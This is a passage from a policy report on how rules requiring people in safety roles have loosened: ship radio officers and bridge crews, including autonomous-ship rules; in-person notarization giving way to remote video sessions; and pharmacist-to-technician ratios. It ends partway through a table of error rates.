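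The United States already had a 1910 law on ship radios, but the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wireless Ship Act of 1910* notes that the law did not address how one operator could listen at all hours. After the Titanic sank, Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, which required operators to hold federal licences and ships to stay on constant radio alert, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

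In 1914 an international conference adopted the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). It required a radio on ships carrying more than 50 passengers and a continuous listening watch on the larger passenger ships. The First World War stopped it from taking effect, and a second version came into force only in 1933.

A continuous watch takes three operators working eight hours each. By the time of the second convention, there was an automatic alarm that reacted to a distress signal, and the convention excused some ships fitted with one from parts of the watch. So two decades after the Titanic sank, a machine was doing some of the operators' listening. But only a person could read and send Morse, and ships required to have a radiotelegraph still had to carry a radio officer.

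### How the automated system works

The Morse system was seriously limited by its compulsory equipment, which reached only about 250 kilometres. A ship in mid-ocean depended on another ship being in range. If the radio officer was hurt, probably nobody else on board could use the telegraph.

The Global Maritime Distress and Safety System (GMDSS) was designed to send the alert ashore as well. If a cargo ship catches fire in the middle of the Atlantic, an officer presses a distress button on the satellite terminal, which sends the ship's name and position ahead of all other traffic. The satellite relays the message to a station on land, which passes it to the nearest rescue coordination centre.

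The officer can also alert nearby ships by digital selective calling. The radio transmits a short coded message that identifies the ship and the kind of emergency, and can add the position and time automatically. Receivers on other ships monitor the distress channels and sound an alarm, so nobody has to be listening for the call. The rescue centre and the ships then talk by voice or exchange text.

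If the ship sinks before anyone presses a button, a beacon floats free and transmits for at least 48 hours. Satellites pick up its signal, and ground stations use it to locate the beacon. Once rescuers are close, transponders in the lifeboats show up on their radar.

The equipment a ship needs depends on where it sails. Short-range radio is enough within 20 or 30 miles of a coast station, medium-range radio reaches about 100 miles, and beyond that a ship needs a satellite terminal or long-range radio.

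Some governments saw no need for a radio officer once ships stopped using Morse, while others wanted a specialist on board for repairs. They compromised by allowing three ways to keep the radio equipment working. A ship can carry duplicates, arrange maintenance on shore, or carry someone who can repair the equipment at sea. Ships that stay within about 100 miles of a coast station need one of these, and ships that go further need two. An owner who chooses duplicates and shore maintenance needs no technician on any route.

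IMO's members adopted the system in November 1988. It took effect on February 1, 1992, and applied in full to new ships from February 1995. On February 1, 1999, it became compulsory for all passenger ships and for cargo ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages.

### The end of the American radio officer

American law lagged behind the treaty. The Communications Act still required large ships to carry a Morse station, so a ship built after February 1995 needed two distress systems, each with its own designated operators. Only Congress could remove the older requirement.

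Shipowners wanted the radio officer requirement removed. UNOLS, which represents the operators of American university research ships, listed "lobbying efforts to eliminate the requirement for Radio Officers" among its topics for a meeting. In 1995 it was following a Senate bill to rewrite the country's telecommunications law, which included a short provision ending the requirement (UNOLS's *Radio Officer- Legislation Status*). The provision became part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Under it, an American ship complying with GMDSS does not need a telegraph station "operated by one or more radio officers or operators", once the Coast Guard has determined that the new equipment works.

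The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates ship radios, changed its rules that April. In *Amendment of the Commission's Rules to Conform the Maritime Service Rules* (1996), the FCC argued that keeping both systems discouraged owners from installing the better one early, and that owners could use the savings to become more competitive in world shipping.

The American Radio Association, the radio officers' union, had asked the FCC to reconsider its GMDSS rules, and the remaining dispute was over repairs at sea. The shipowners' association opposed the petition, and the FCC rejected it in July 1998, six months before the final deadline. The FCC found that duplicate equipment and shore maintenance were as effective as a technician on board (FCC's *Global Maritime Distress and Safety System* (1998)). In response to the union's safety argument, it said that the two licensed operators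 required by the new rules were safer than one specialist who might be injured.

This answers the fear that nobody could send a message, but both operators could still have other duties. In an emergency, one had to drop those duties and handle only the radio. The Nautical Institute's *The Demise of the Morse Code* criticized making distress communications an extra job for the officers on the bridge. IMO recorded that some experts shared this concern. They thought an officer would have to leave other work for the radio just when the ship could least spare one. A dedicated radio officer would avoid this conflict because they have no more urgent work during a fire.

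In a letter published as *GMDSS*, an experienced radio officer objected that nobody had proved the new system to be as effective, reliable or simple as Morse with automatic alarms. The complaint was fair, since the system was still only planned. But the writer was also defending his own profession, and no radio officer could overcome the old system's short range.

### False alerts and who answers them

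The new system's worst early problem was false alarms. IMO reported an estimate that more than 90% of the alerts sent through some parts of GMDSS in 1996 were false. It mainly blamed users who lacked training or practice, along with equipment that critics called overcomplicated. Removing the specialists probably made this worse, because it left the equipment to people who rarely used it.

IMO responded with a standard distress button that has a protective cover and must be held down for three seconds to work. By 1999, manufacturers and coastal states were reporting an average of one false alert every 50 years from each of the newer alarms. Even at that rate, false alerts can far outnumber real ones. If 10,000 ships each carry one such alarm, they produce 200 false alerts a year, and if 20 of those ships also send a genuine alert, 91% of the total is false. Rescuers can avoid an unnecessary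 search by contacting the ship before sending anyone.

Morse also played a part in IMO's best example of the system at work. In December 1994 the cruise ship Achille Lauro caught fire off the Horn of Africa. A rescue centre in Norway first heard of the fire from a livestock carrier, which called by satellite to pass on a report that another ship had sent over 500 kHz, the old Morse distress frequency. The centre then directed nearby ships by satellite. Nearly 1,000 people survived, and two died.

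Bridge officers now handle distress traffic. In the United States, the requirement for two operators changed after January 2002. A U.S. Coast Guard policy letter instead set conditions for the master, the chief mate and every officer who keeps a navigation watch. More people have the skill than under the radio officer system, although each practises it less.

The loss of the radio officer looks much more like the end of an obsolete job than the loss of a protection. The mandate existed because an operator had gone to bed and missed a distress call, and an automatic receiver can listen at all hours. Ships did lose someone who could repair the equipment and concentrate on the radio in a crisis. Rescue statistics can't isolate the effect of that loss, because ships adopted satellites and beacons over the same period.

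### How many people a ship needs

The flag state, the country that registers the ship, decides the minimum size of the whole crew. SOLAS requires it to issue each ship with a minimum safe manning document, which lists how many people the ship must carry and their qualifications. IMO's principles list factors for the flag state to consider, including the ship's size, engines, automation, cargo and route, and the work of keeping watch and fighting fires, but they don't set a number. The owner usually proposes one, and the flag state accepts or changes it.

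The certificate then sets the minimum crew size for that one ship, which can be zero. *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, gives the minimum safe manning of X18, a remotely supervised survey boat less than five metres long, as 0.

Ocean-going cargo ships commonly carried 40 or more people in the 1950s, while today's far larger ships typically carry 20 to 25. Much of the work disappeared as diesel engines replaced steam, alarms allowed engine rooms to run unattended at night, and containers removed most of the cargo handling. Owners also moved maintenance ashore, as they did for the radios.

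Countries compete to register ships, which makes it harder to stop crew reductions at a safe level. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, mostly for owners based elsewhere, and earn fees from it. If one of them required two more officers on every ship, owners could register in another country. Railroads can't avoid crew rules this way because their track can't be moved. Port inspectors can detain a foreign ship that has fewer crew than its certificate requires, but they generally accept the number on the certificate. It is hard to say how much of the decline in crew sizes came from this competition, because automation also reduced crews on ships registered in stricter countries.

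The number of officers determines how much they can rest. Three officers who share the bridge equally each stand watch for 56 hours a week, while two each stand watch for 84. International rules require at least ten hours of rest in any 24, and two officers who alternate six hours on and six off get twelve. The schedule is legal only if their other duties, such as paperwork, inspections and cargo, take no more than two hours a day.

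### The Commodore Goodwill

In December 2022 the Commodore Goodwill, a freight ship registered in the Bahamas, hit the fishing boat L'Ecume II off Jersey and killed its three crew. The freight ship was on autopilot, with an officer and a lookout on the bridge. According to Island FM's *Fishermen's inquests conclude as marine safety investigation is made public*, investigators found that the officer thought small course changes would be enough to pass the boat at a short distance. The fishing boat's skipper was almost certainly below deck repairing an electrical fault.

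The officer had sent the lookout to breakfast. The lookout was back before the collision, but *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse* (Davies, 2026) reports that investigators found he was "not sufficiently integrated into the bridge team". The investigators said that fleets worldwide had come to treat sending lookouts away as normal. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Commodore Goodwill v L’Ecume II* (2026) also warns that crews who routinely mute alarms are not using them correctly.

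The crew had recently switched to "rolling eights", eight hours on duty and eight off. In a 24-hour period that begins with a shift, a crew member works eight hours, rests eight and works eight more, which leaves two hours less than the minimum rest. Because the cycle lasts 16 hours, bedtime also shifts by eight hours each day. The investigators calculated that the crew were 5.3 times more likely than normal to have a lapse in attention, and thought fatigue was probably a significant contributing factor. The 5.3 figure is an estimate of the risk from such a schedule and can't show that a lapse caused this collision.

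A court in Jersey jailed the officer for 20 months for endangering ships or people, after the jury failed to agree on manslaughter charges. Two people were on the bridge, so a manning certificate that required one more crew member might not have improved the lookout. But the two could have slept more if the ship had used the extra person to shorten shifts.

### Alone on the bridge

Some ships have only one person on the bridge even when the rules require a lookout. In March 2025 the container ship Solong struck an anchored tanker off eastern England, and one person died. The Solong's officer was alone on the bridge in patchy visibility, and neither ship had a dedicated lookout, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*.

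Larger cargo ships must have a bridge watch alarm, which sounds if the person on duty shows no sign of activity. It works like a train's alerter, but it has to wake someone because a ship can't simply stop. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015) recommended a similar safeguard for smaller cargo ships after a skipper fell asleep and ran aground.

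A bridge watch alarm only works if it is switched on. In May 2025 the 135-metre container ship NCL Salten ran ashore a few metres from a house near Trondheim, and CBS News' *A 440-foot ship nearly hit a Norway cabin as its owner slept* reported that the only person on the bridge had been asleep. Inspectors found that someone had switched off the watch alarm (The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025)). The captain told a court that he had forgotten to turn it on because a cargo problem had distracted him, and he received a 30-day suspended sentence, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*.

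MAIB has begun to question the watchkeeper's job itself. In its annual report for 2024, it found no sign that collisions and groundings of merchant ships were declining (Pinsent Masons, 2025). It also wrote that "humans do not make good monitors" and are often reluctant to use the alerts that would warn them (Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*). This could justify either more automation or better-rested crews with more to do, but it gives little support for leaving one tired person to watch an autopilot.

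### A master who need not be aboard

In May 2026 IMO adopted the MASS Code, its first code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. The code took effect on July 1 but is not mandatory. Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), members would adopt a binding version by July 2030, to take effect on January 1, 2032. Until then, governments can try out the voluntary code and report what they learn.

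Every ship under the code must have a master, who always has overall responsibility but may be ashore. Crew members who manage the ship, on board or remotely, should be able to understand what the system reports, check its decisions, and intervene or override it (Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026)). A master ashore can't inspect a fire or free a jammed rudder, and if governments let one master take charge of several ships, the master's ability to oversee each one will depend as much on the number of ships as on the quality of the link.

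The code aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. That target could be demanding if regulators compare an autonomous ship with a conventional one that has a rested officer, an attentive lookout and working alarms, but it would be much easier to meet if they use the Commodore Goodwill or the NCL Salten for comparison.

Uncrewed craft have already been in collisions. X18 sank in September 2025 after colliding with a boat carrying workers to a wind farm in the North Sea. At 840 kilograms, it was far too small for the MASS Code to cover, so countries will have to decide in their own rules who monitors boats like it. In October 2026, American investigators called for new rules after a pleasure boat and an uncrewed government research vessel collided on Lake Erie. They found that the research vessel was hard to detect and not properly monitored (Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls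 for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*).

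## Notaries and the end of in-person presence

A notary is an official witness to signatures. American notaries need no law degree, and many also have ordinary jobs in banks or offices. They provide accountability rather than the physical safety that a pilot or a train conductor might provide. If a family later disputes a power of attorney or the sale of a house, an identifiable official can vouch for what happened when the person signed.

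According to the National Association of Secretaries of State's *Remote Electronic Notarization*, a notary has to establish that the signature is authentic, that the signer knows what the document is, and that the signer is acting voluntarily. Meeting in person helped with all three. The notary could compare the signer's face with a photograph, handle the identity card, ask what the document was for, and notice a relative answering on the signer's behalf. An impostor also had to sit in front of a witness and risk arrest.

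Long before anyone proposed notarizing by video, in-person notaries often did much less than this. The National Notary Association's *Paper, Pixels, and Policy* (2026) notes that two notaries helped September 11 hijackers obtain false identification. During the foreclosure crisis, mortgage companies bypassed notarial procedures and "robosigned" as many as 10,000 affidavits a month. A person signing that many in 160 working hours would have less than a minute for each.

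### A remote session, step by step

Suppose a woman in Seattle wants to sign a deed before a notary in Spokane. She uploads the deed and an image of her driving licence. An outside company then checks the licence against public or private records, a step called "credential analysis". Next she answers questions from such records, perhaps about a former address or an old car loan. NASS (2023) specifies that she must not have supplied the answers beforehand, the way people do for password reminders.

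The notary meets her on live video, compares her face with the licence, and asks whether she understands the deed and is signing freely. She signs on screen, and the notary adds a "tamper-evident" electronic signature and seal, which make any later change to the document detectable. Typically, software calculates a code from the whole file and locks it with a key that only the notary controls. If someone changes the buyer's name, the file no longer matches the code.

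The system records the whole session. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Electronic Notarial Acts* (2026), the notary must normally keep the recording for at least ten years. The notary must also use at least two types of identity check, unless the notary knows the signer or a credible witness vouches for them. The recording, which an ordinary paper notarization lacks, is probably the biggest gain in accountability, because a court can watch the signer instead of relying on a notary's memory of a short meeting years earlier.

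From January 2027, Washington notaries will be able to notarize paper documents remotely. The signer will sign on camera, add a declaration under penalty of perjury that the document is the one the notary saw, and send it off within three days. The bill allowing this passed 96–0 in one chamber and 47–0 in the other.

### From Virginia to nearly every state

Virginia passed the first remote notarization law in 2011, and it took effect in 2012. Montana followed in 2015, and Nevada and Texas in 2017. The National Notary Association counts 22 states with such laws by the start of the pandemic, so adoption had sped up well before people had to avoid meeting in person.

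In the spring of 2020, New York's governor allowed notarization by video through an executive order, and Arkansas passed an emergency law on March 30, according to Homeownership Matters' *States Seek Electronic Notarization During Pandemic*. Some of these measures were temporary. Illinois legislators approved remote notarization that June only for the duration of the emergency, and by August 2021 the law firm DLA Piper (2021) found it unclear whether the state still allowed any form of it. But most states ended up with permanent laws, and some emergency waivers in health care also became permanent.

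NASS now counts 47 states and the District of Columbia with remote notarization laws. The National Notary Association's 2025 total is 48 states, which probably includes the District, as its survey did. Software vendors' counts have varied, partly because some states allowed only a pen-and-paper version. In 2021, DocMagic's *38 states allow remote notarization as RON, RIN and IPEN gain momentum* included two such states. Georgia is one of the few states without a law. Its House passed a bill in March 2026, but by July the Senate had not agreed to the House's changes.

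### Redefining presence

Many older statutes require someone to appear before a notary. The Utah Legislature's *Remote notarization procedures* (2026) allows a video call to meet that requirement without amending each statute. A single sentence provides that a lawful remote notarization satisfies any state law that requires someone to "personally appear before, or be in the presence of, a notary". The Georgia General Assembly's *SB 8* (2026) would reach the same result by adding video to the definitions of "appear" and "in the presence of".

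This is remote substitution without any reduction in the number of notaries per document. A document that needs a notary's certificate is still incomplete without one. When legislators removed the requirement that the signer and notary share a room, they also added many new ones, including identity checks and recordings. The average state's main notary law grew from 3,502 words in 2000 to 9,481 in 2025, and the National Notary Association attributes more of the growth to electronic and remote notarization than to any other kind of reform.

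### California and Congress

California's governor signed a remote notarization law in September 2023, but the state's notaries still can't use it. The remote provisions start when the state finishes the necessary computer system or on January 1, 2030, whichever comes first, according to the California Secretary of State's *SB 696 (Portantino) Notaries Public* (2023). The Secretary of State can avoid the 2030 deadline if it reports by the start of 2029 that the system won't be ready, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026).

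The delay does little to preserve in-person meetings, because California accepts acknowledgments that notaries in other states lawfully take, so a Californian can already sign before an online notary elsewhere. As with ship registration, a strict jurisdiction may lose business without stopping the practice.

The US Congress' *SECURE Notarization Act of 2025* (2025), a bill first introduced in March 2020, would require every state to recognize remote notarizations that affect interstate commerce. It would also let notaries in all states work remotely if they check identities and keep a recording for at least five years. The current House and Senate versions were still in committee in July 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *Bill Tracking Report* (2026).

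Under the bill, if a notary skipped a required step, that alone would not invalidate the notarization, although a victim could still challenge the deed for fraud, duress or incapacity. This would protect an honest buyer from losing a house over a notary's clerical error. It would also give the buyer and the lender less reason to check that the notary had followed the safeguards.

### Who gained and who resisted

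The main burden of the mandate was getting people to the same place at the same time, rather than paying the notary, whose fee most states cap at $5 to $10 for each act. Colorado lets notaries charge up to $15 for a paper notarization and $25 for an online one. A signer who values time at $20 an hour recovers the extra $10 if the video call saves half an hour of travel. There don't appear to be independent measurements of how much time people save.

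Lenders and title insurers pushed hardest for remote notarization. The Office of Senator Warner (2025) published endorsements of the federal bill from both industries' trade groups, which emphasized convenience. Title insurers pay claims when a deed turns out to be forged, so their support is some evidence that they don't expect remote notarization to increase their losses much. But they also earn premiums on closings, so extra business could offset some losses from extra fraud.

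The software platforms gained a new market, since notaries don't build or control the systems they use. Notaries had mixed interests. A notary who earns a living by driving to hospitals and homes may lose work to online competitors, but can also take on distant customers. DocMagic, which sells software for mortgage closings, reported that the California League of Independent Notaries opposed the federal bill in 2021. By 2026 the League supported a bill to prepare California's law for remote notarization, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1977 (Irwin)*.

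Secretaries of state mainly defended their own authority. Their association wrote national standards for remote notarization while taking no position on whether states should allow it. In 2020 it renewed a resolution that only the state officials who commission notaries should set standards for new forms of notarization.

### The evidence on fraud

According to *Remote Online Notarization*, from the legal publisher Chambers, remote identity checks appear much more robust than a notary's glance at a card. It also reports a belief that notaries are worse at judging on a screen whether signers understand a document and are acting freely. Both points are plausible. An impostor may be able to buy a convincing fake card but not know the owner's former addresses. But a son pressuring his mother probably knows the answers to her identity questions and can stand just outside the camera's view.

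No published figures seem to compare how often fraud occurs in remote and in-person notarizations. Researchers could compile them, since Washington and other states require the notary's certificate to show when a signer appeared by video. They would need to sort proven forgeries by method and find the total number of notarizations of each kind. But recordings make remote fraud easier to prove, so remote notarization could look worse in court records even if it were safer.

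The National Notary Association warns that criminals use counterfeit or stolen notary credentials to transfer property. A thief with a fake stamp can forge both the owner's signature and the notary's without meeting anyone. Banning video notarization would not stop this kind of fraud, but calling the real notary to check might.

Deepfakes, artificially generated images or voices of real people, are a more direct threat to remote notarization. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. The call showed that a live video conversation is no longer strong evidence of who is on the other end, although it was not a notarization and nobody had checked the callers' identities first.

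Notaries will also get very little practice at catching impostors. If one session in 100,000 involves an impostor, a notary who holds ten sessions a day, 250 days a year, would meet one every 40 years. A platform that handles a million sessions a year would have ten impostor sessions annually and could compare them.

### Alabama's missing ban

In February 2026, Alabama legislators proposed requiring in-person notarization again for some property transfers. The synopsis of the Alabama Legislature's *HB426* (2026) described a ban on remote notarization of transfer documents "under certain circumstances". The bill also included advice for title agents and lawyers to choose a notary near an absent owner, so that a neutral person would be there in person at the signing.

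The Senate's version, the Alabama Legislature's *SB292* (2026), became law in April and took effect on October 1. Its title still refers to prohibiting remote notarization of deeds for certain transactions, but its notary provisions contain no such ban and no longer include the advice about choosing a nearby notary.

Legislators tightened the rules for remote sessions instead. The signer must be in the United States, which excludes soldiers stationed abroad, although the title insurers' trade group had cited military families as a reason to expand remote notarization. The notary must judge whether the signer seems competent and free from pressure, and must refuse to continue if the connection is not secure or the signer's image "appears to be artificially generated", a safeguard that depends on the notary noticing the problem.

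The law now requires a remote notary to turn away a signer who seems confused or coerced, but only allows a notary meeting the signer in person to do so. The National Notary Association's *AL Senate Bill 292* (2026) calls this difference curious and argues that the same standard should apply to both. That seems right, since a confused signer needs the same protection over video as in person.

Much of the Alabama law relies on people other than the notary. The closing agent must verify the seller's identity before certain sales of vacant or rented property with no mortgage. After a fraudulent sale, the state securities commission can declare the transfer void, subject to appeal, and a new fund can compensate the owner.

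Other states have tightened their rules for notarization on paper. In July 2026, Virginia, where remote notarization began, stopped letting notaries identify signers by personal acquaintance. It also now requires them to keep records of paper notarizations for five years. Utah now requires notaries to keep a journal. A Michigan bill would reinstate authority for remote notarial acts, which suggests that some of that authority had lapsed. There is little sign of a wider return to physical presence.

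### Whether the notary is still needed

Software and outside companies now do much of the identity checking, which leaves the notary to judge whether signers understand the document and are signing willingly. The National Notary Association, whose members have a stake in the question, says that technology can't replace this human judgment. The argument is strongest when a frail person is signing away a house, and much weaker for routine paperwork, where the notary may ask one question and accept the answer.

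The Utah Legislature's *Electronic Records Amendments* (2026) lets county recorders accept "digitally authenticated" documents without a notary if the state archivist approves the county's system. The identity checks must be at least as strong as those for remote notarization, and the technology must reveal any later changes to the document. The definition doesn't require anyone to check that the signer understands the document or is acting freely. The bill as introduced would have given these records the same legal effect as notarized documents, but the summary of the enacted version omits that provision.

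Removing the notary also removes someone to hold responsible, though a notary may not be able to pay for much of a loss. Georgia's bill would require a remote notary to carry a bond of $2,000, less than 1% of the value of a $300,000 house. A remote notary relies on another company's identity checks and could be blamed for that company's mistake. Some legislatures have begun to address this. California's 2023 law makes platforms liable if they break its rules (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 696 (Portantino)*, 2023), and Washington's law makes it easier to serve technology providers with a lawsuit.

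Some states are dropping notarization altogether for certain vehicle paperwork. In 2026 Maryland repealed its requirement for a notarized bill of sale for certain used-vehicle transfers, and Oklahoma exempted many electronic filings by car dealers and lenders from notarization. From January 2027, Hawaii will let insurers take ownership of written-off cars with electronic signatures and no notary. In return, the insurers must cover the government's losses from any resulting claims.

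## Pharmacists: technician ratios, delegated checking and remote verification

In American pharmacies, technicians do most of the physical work of filling prescriptions, and a pharmacist is responsible for the result. States still require a pharmacist, but many have let each one oversee more technicians, and some have let technicians take over the final check or let pharmacists do part of their job remotely.

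### From prescription to bottle

Suppose a doctor sends a pharmacy an electronic prescription for a blood thinner. A technician usually sees it first, enters it into the pharmacy's system and catches many of the mistakes at that point, according to *The Hidden Role of Community Pharmacy Technicians in Ensuring Patient Safety*. A pharmacist then decides whether the drug and dose suit the patient. If the patient also takes a painkiller that makes bleeding more likely, the pharmacist may call the doctor.

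Next, a technician counts the tablets and labels the bottle. In the final check, called product verification, the pharmacist opens the bottle, rereads the label, checks the drug's code number and compares the tablets with a reference picture (*Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* describes these steps). The pharmacist then tells the patient how to take the drug.

States have traditionally allowed only pharmacists to do the clinical review, make the final check and advise patients. Minnesota Statutes' *151.102 Pharmacy Technician* (2025) lets technicians do only work that doesn't require a pharmacist's professional judgment, and makes the pharmacist responsible for all the technicians' work. The final check is the easiest of these steps to delegate, because it mostly requires care and good eyesight, while the clinical review requires years of training.

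Pharmacists can face severe consequences for approving a technician's error. In 2006 a technician at an Ohio hospital mixed a two-year-old's chemotherapy with a salt solution that was far too strong, and the supervising pharmacist approved it. The child, Emily Jerry, died, and a court later sent the pharmacist to jail. A foundation named after Emily objected when New Mexico abolished its limit on technicians per pharmacist in 2013.

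### How the limits rose

Minnesota's statute has gradually let pharmacists supervise more technicians. The 1997 version allowed two per pharmacist (Minnesota Legislature's *151.102 Pharmacy technician*). By 2005 a pharmacy could add a third if at least one technician held a national certificate, according to Minnesota Statutes' *151.102 Pharmacy technician* (2005). The limit is now three, or four on the same condition. A pharmacist in charge, who is legally responsible for running the pharmacy, can petition for more, and the petition succeeds automatically if the state pharmacy board doesn't reject it within 90 days. Every version has required "personal and direct supervision".

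In January 2026 a task force of pharmacists and technicians advised the Minnesota Board of Pharmacy (2026) to abolish the limit on technicians per pharmacist or raise it to six. Only four of the 15 members worked in community pharmacies, where the dispute over staffing is sharpest. The task force argued that no other medical profession limits support staff by ratio, but Medicare's payment rules do limit how many anesthesia cases one physician can direct at once.

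The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4966* (2026), introduced in April, would have deleted the limit and barred the board from setting another, while keeping the words "personal and direct supervision". The bill did not pass. FastDemocracy's *HF 4966* (2026) shows no action after the House referred it to a committee, and the list of 2026 amendments in Minnesota Statutes' *Pharmacy Practice and Wholesale Distribution Act* (2025) does not include the section on technicians.

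Elsewhere, states have mostly loosened their limits. Broughel and Yatsyshina (2021), in *Pharmacy Technician Ratio Requirements*, counted 18 states without a limit in 2016 and 22 in 2020. Nine other states relaxed their limits over those years, and only Tennessee tightened its rule. During the pandemic, at least seven states loosened or suspended their limits or allowed exceptions. By January 2026, the Minnesota task force counted 26 states without a limit, plus the District of Columbia. It found no state that had tightened its limit in the previous five years.

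In September 2019, Washington State replaced its limit of three technicians per pharmacist with a performance standard. According to the National Association of Chain Drug Stores (NACDS), the pharmacy manager now chooses the number of technicians and must ensure that the pharmacists on duty can "satisfactorily" supervise them. The rule includes no measure of satisfactory supervision, so an inspector would have trouble proving that a manager had chosen too many technicians.

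### California's compromise

California had one of the strictest limits. A pharmacist working without another pharmacist could have only one technician, not counting those doing purely clerical work. *AB 1503* (2025), the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's analysis of a bill to renew the state pharmacy board, records a proposal to allow four technicians per pharmacist.

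NACDS said the change would shorten waits and let pharmacists spend more time on work that needs their expertise. The California Pharmacists Association also supported a higher ratio. The United Nurses Associations of California, a health workers' union, replied that pharmacists were already overworked and that supervising four technicians would be "orders of magnitude" more work. The union exaggerated, since four is only four times the strictest old limit, but a fourfold increase could still leave pharmacists much less time for each check.

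A higher limit on technicians per pharmacist creates jobs for technicians, but can also mean more work for each pharmacist they depend on. At a hearing reported in the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Licensing Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), a technician defended the existing ratio. Board members asked whether hospitals might use technicians to replace better-paid pharmacists. The head of pharmacy at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, answered that technicians were freeing pharmacists for more advanced work.

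Legislators settled on a maximum of three technicians per pharmacist, and the governor signed the bill in October 2025. Under the new law, the pharmacist in charge chooses the ratio up to that maximum and must provide enough staff to prevent fatigue and distraction (California State Board of Pharmacy's *The Script* (2026)). The pharmacist in charge knows how busy the pharmacy is, but in a chain store works for the company that saves money when staffing is thin. An earlier version of the bill therefore required the board to write rules against pressure from owners and managers.

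### Seconds per prescription

Suppose each technician can prepare 20 prescriptions an hour, there are enough prescriptions to keep every technician busy, and one pharmacist does both the clinical review and the final check. In the last column, the pharmacist spends 15 minutes of each hour taking phone calls, answering technicians' questions and advising patients.

| Technicians per pharmacist | Prescriptions per hour | Seconds for each, with no other work | Seconds for each, after 15 minutes of other work |
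|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 180 | 135 |
| 2 | 40 | 90 | 68 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| 4 | 80 | 45 | 34 |
| 6 | 120 | 30 | 23 |
| 8 | 160 | 23 | 17 |

With six technicians, the pharmacist would have 23 seconds to consider a patient's other drugs and inspect the tablets. The actual time would probably be shorter, because more customers would also mean more questions. In a 1990s survey, pharmacists registered in Tasmania typically put the safe maximum at 150 prescriptions in a nine-hour day, or about 17 an hour. That was an opinion rather than a measured limit, but it is lower than even the rate in the first row of the table.

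The example depends heavily on prescriptions rising with the number of technicians. If a pharmacy hires two more technicians and still fills 20 prescriptions an hour, the pharmacist keeps three minutes for each and has more help with everything else. If a chain instead uses the higher ratio to employ fewer pharmacists, the time per prescription falls. Replacing a pharmacist with a technician saves about $94,000 a year at the median wages BLS reported for May 2024. A ratio therefore limits the pharmacist's workload only indirectly, and a cap on prescriptions per pharmacist would be more direct.

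### What the evidence shows about workload

Malone, Abarca and Skrepnek (2007), in *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics*, used survey data and insurance claims from 672 community pharmacies to look for dispensed combinations of drugs that might interact dangerously. Pharmacies that filled more prescriptions per pharmacist hour dispensed such combinations more often, with an odds ratio of 1.03. If that figure applies to each additional prescription per hour, as seems likely, ten more an hour would raise the odds by about a third.

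This finding is a reason to worry about rushed clinical reviews, but the study measured workload rather than technician ratios. Busy pharmacies may also serve sicker patients who take more drugs. A potential interaction is not necessarily a dispensing error, because a doctor may prescribe a risky combination deliberately.

Broughel and Yatsyshina, of the Mercatus Center, argue against ratio limits. They say the limits may raise the cost of care because technicians earn much less than pharmacists, and that a pharmacist without enough help can get distracted by routine tasks. They found little or no academic evidence that the limits protect patients, and say pharmacies in states without them don't appear to be less safe. However, their paper gives no error rates for those states and no estimate of how much the limits cost.

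Much of the evidence on ratios compares states, and it cannot isolate the effect of the ratio because states also differ in how they train technicians, how much automation their pharmacies use and how they collect error reports. A limit of four technicians per pharmacist also has no effect in a pharmacy that would have used only two anyway. A lack of evidence that the limits help therefore does not show that abolishing them is harmless.

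California may eventually provide a better test because its pharmacies must report medication errors. Researchers could compare pharmacies that added technicians after the new law with similar pharmacies that did not. They would need to know how many prescriptions each pharmacist handled and account for the other duties the law gave pharmacists.

### Action against the chains

California limits how much help a pharmacist can have, but it also sets a minimum. A 2018 law bars community pharmacies from making a pharmacist work without another employee available to assist while the store is open. A 2023 law requires chain pharmacies to have at least one clerk or technician dedicated to pharmacy work, and lets the board close a pharmacy if management doesn't fix dangerous conditions.

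The board can seek up to $150,000 when a chain's policy causes a violation. By 2025 it had issued 195 citations under its expanded powers over chains, and the companies had appealed the vast majority, according to the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development. Some of these citations may not have involved staffing. The board also reported complaints that pharmacies were breaking the staffing rules, and asked for access to work schedules so it could check. In Ohio, CVS agreed in 2024 to pay about $1.5 million to settle allegations of understaffing.

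The California Community Pharmacy Coalition supported more technicians per pharmacist but objected to a proposal that chains schedule pharmacists with overlapping shifts when offering services such as testing. It said the extra pharmacist would make new clinical services too expensive. This objection is hard to reconcile with the argument that more technicians would free pharmacists for clinical care, because without a second pharmacist, the same person would still have to review prescriptions while providing the new services.

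### Technicians checking technicians

In "tech-check-tech", a second technician does the final product check and the pharmacist still does the clinical review. The evidence on this is much more direct than the evidence on ratios because researchers have measured how often technicians and pharmacists miss mistakes.

Ambrose, Saya and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication cassettes*, compared how accurately the two groups checked trays of individual doses loaded for each patient at two hospitals in Los Angeles County. Miller, Cesarz and Rough (2018), in *Evaluation of community pharmacy tech-check-tech as a strategy for practice advancement*, tested having technicians check other technicians' work in a pharmacy that served outpatients and mail-order customers. The largest community trial cited here, which Andreski, Martin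 and colleagues (2020) reported in *Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice*, ran in Wisconsin after a pilot in Iowa.

| Study | Sample | Pharmacists' error rate | Technicians' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambrose and colleagues | 29 pharmacists and 41 trainee checkers at two hospitals | 0.48% | 0.11% |
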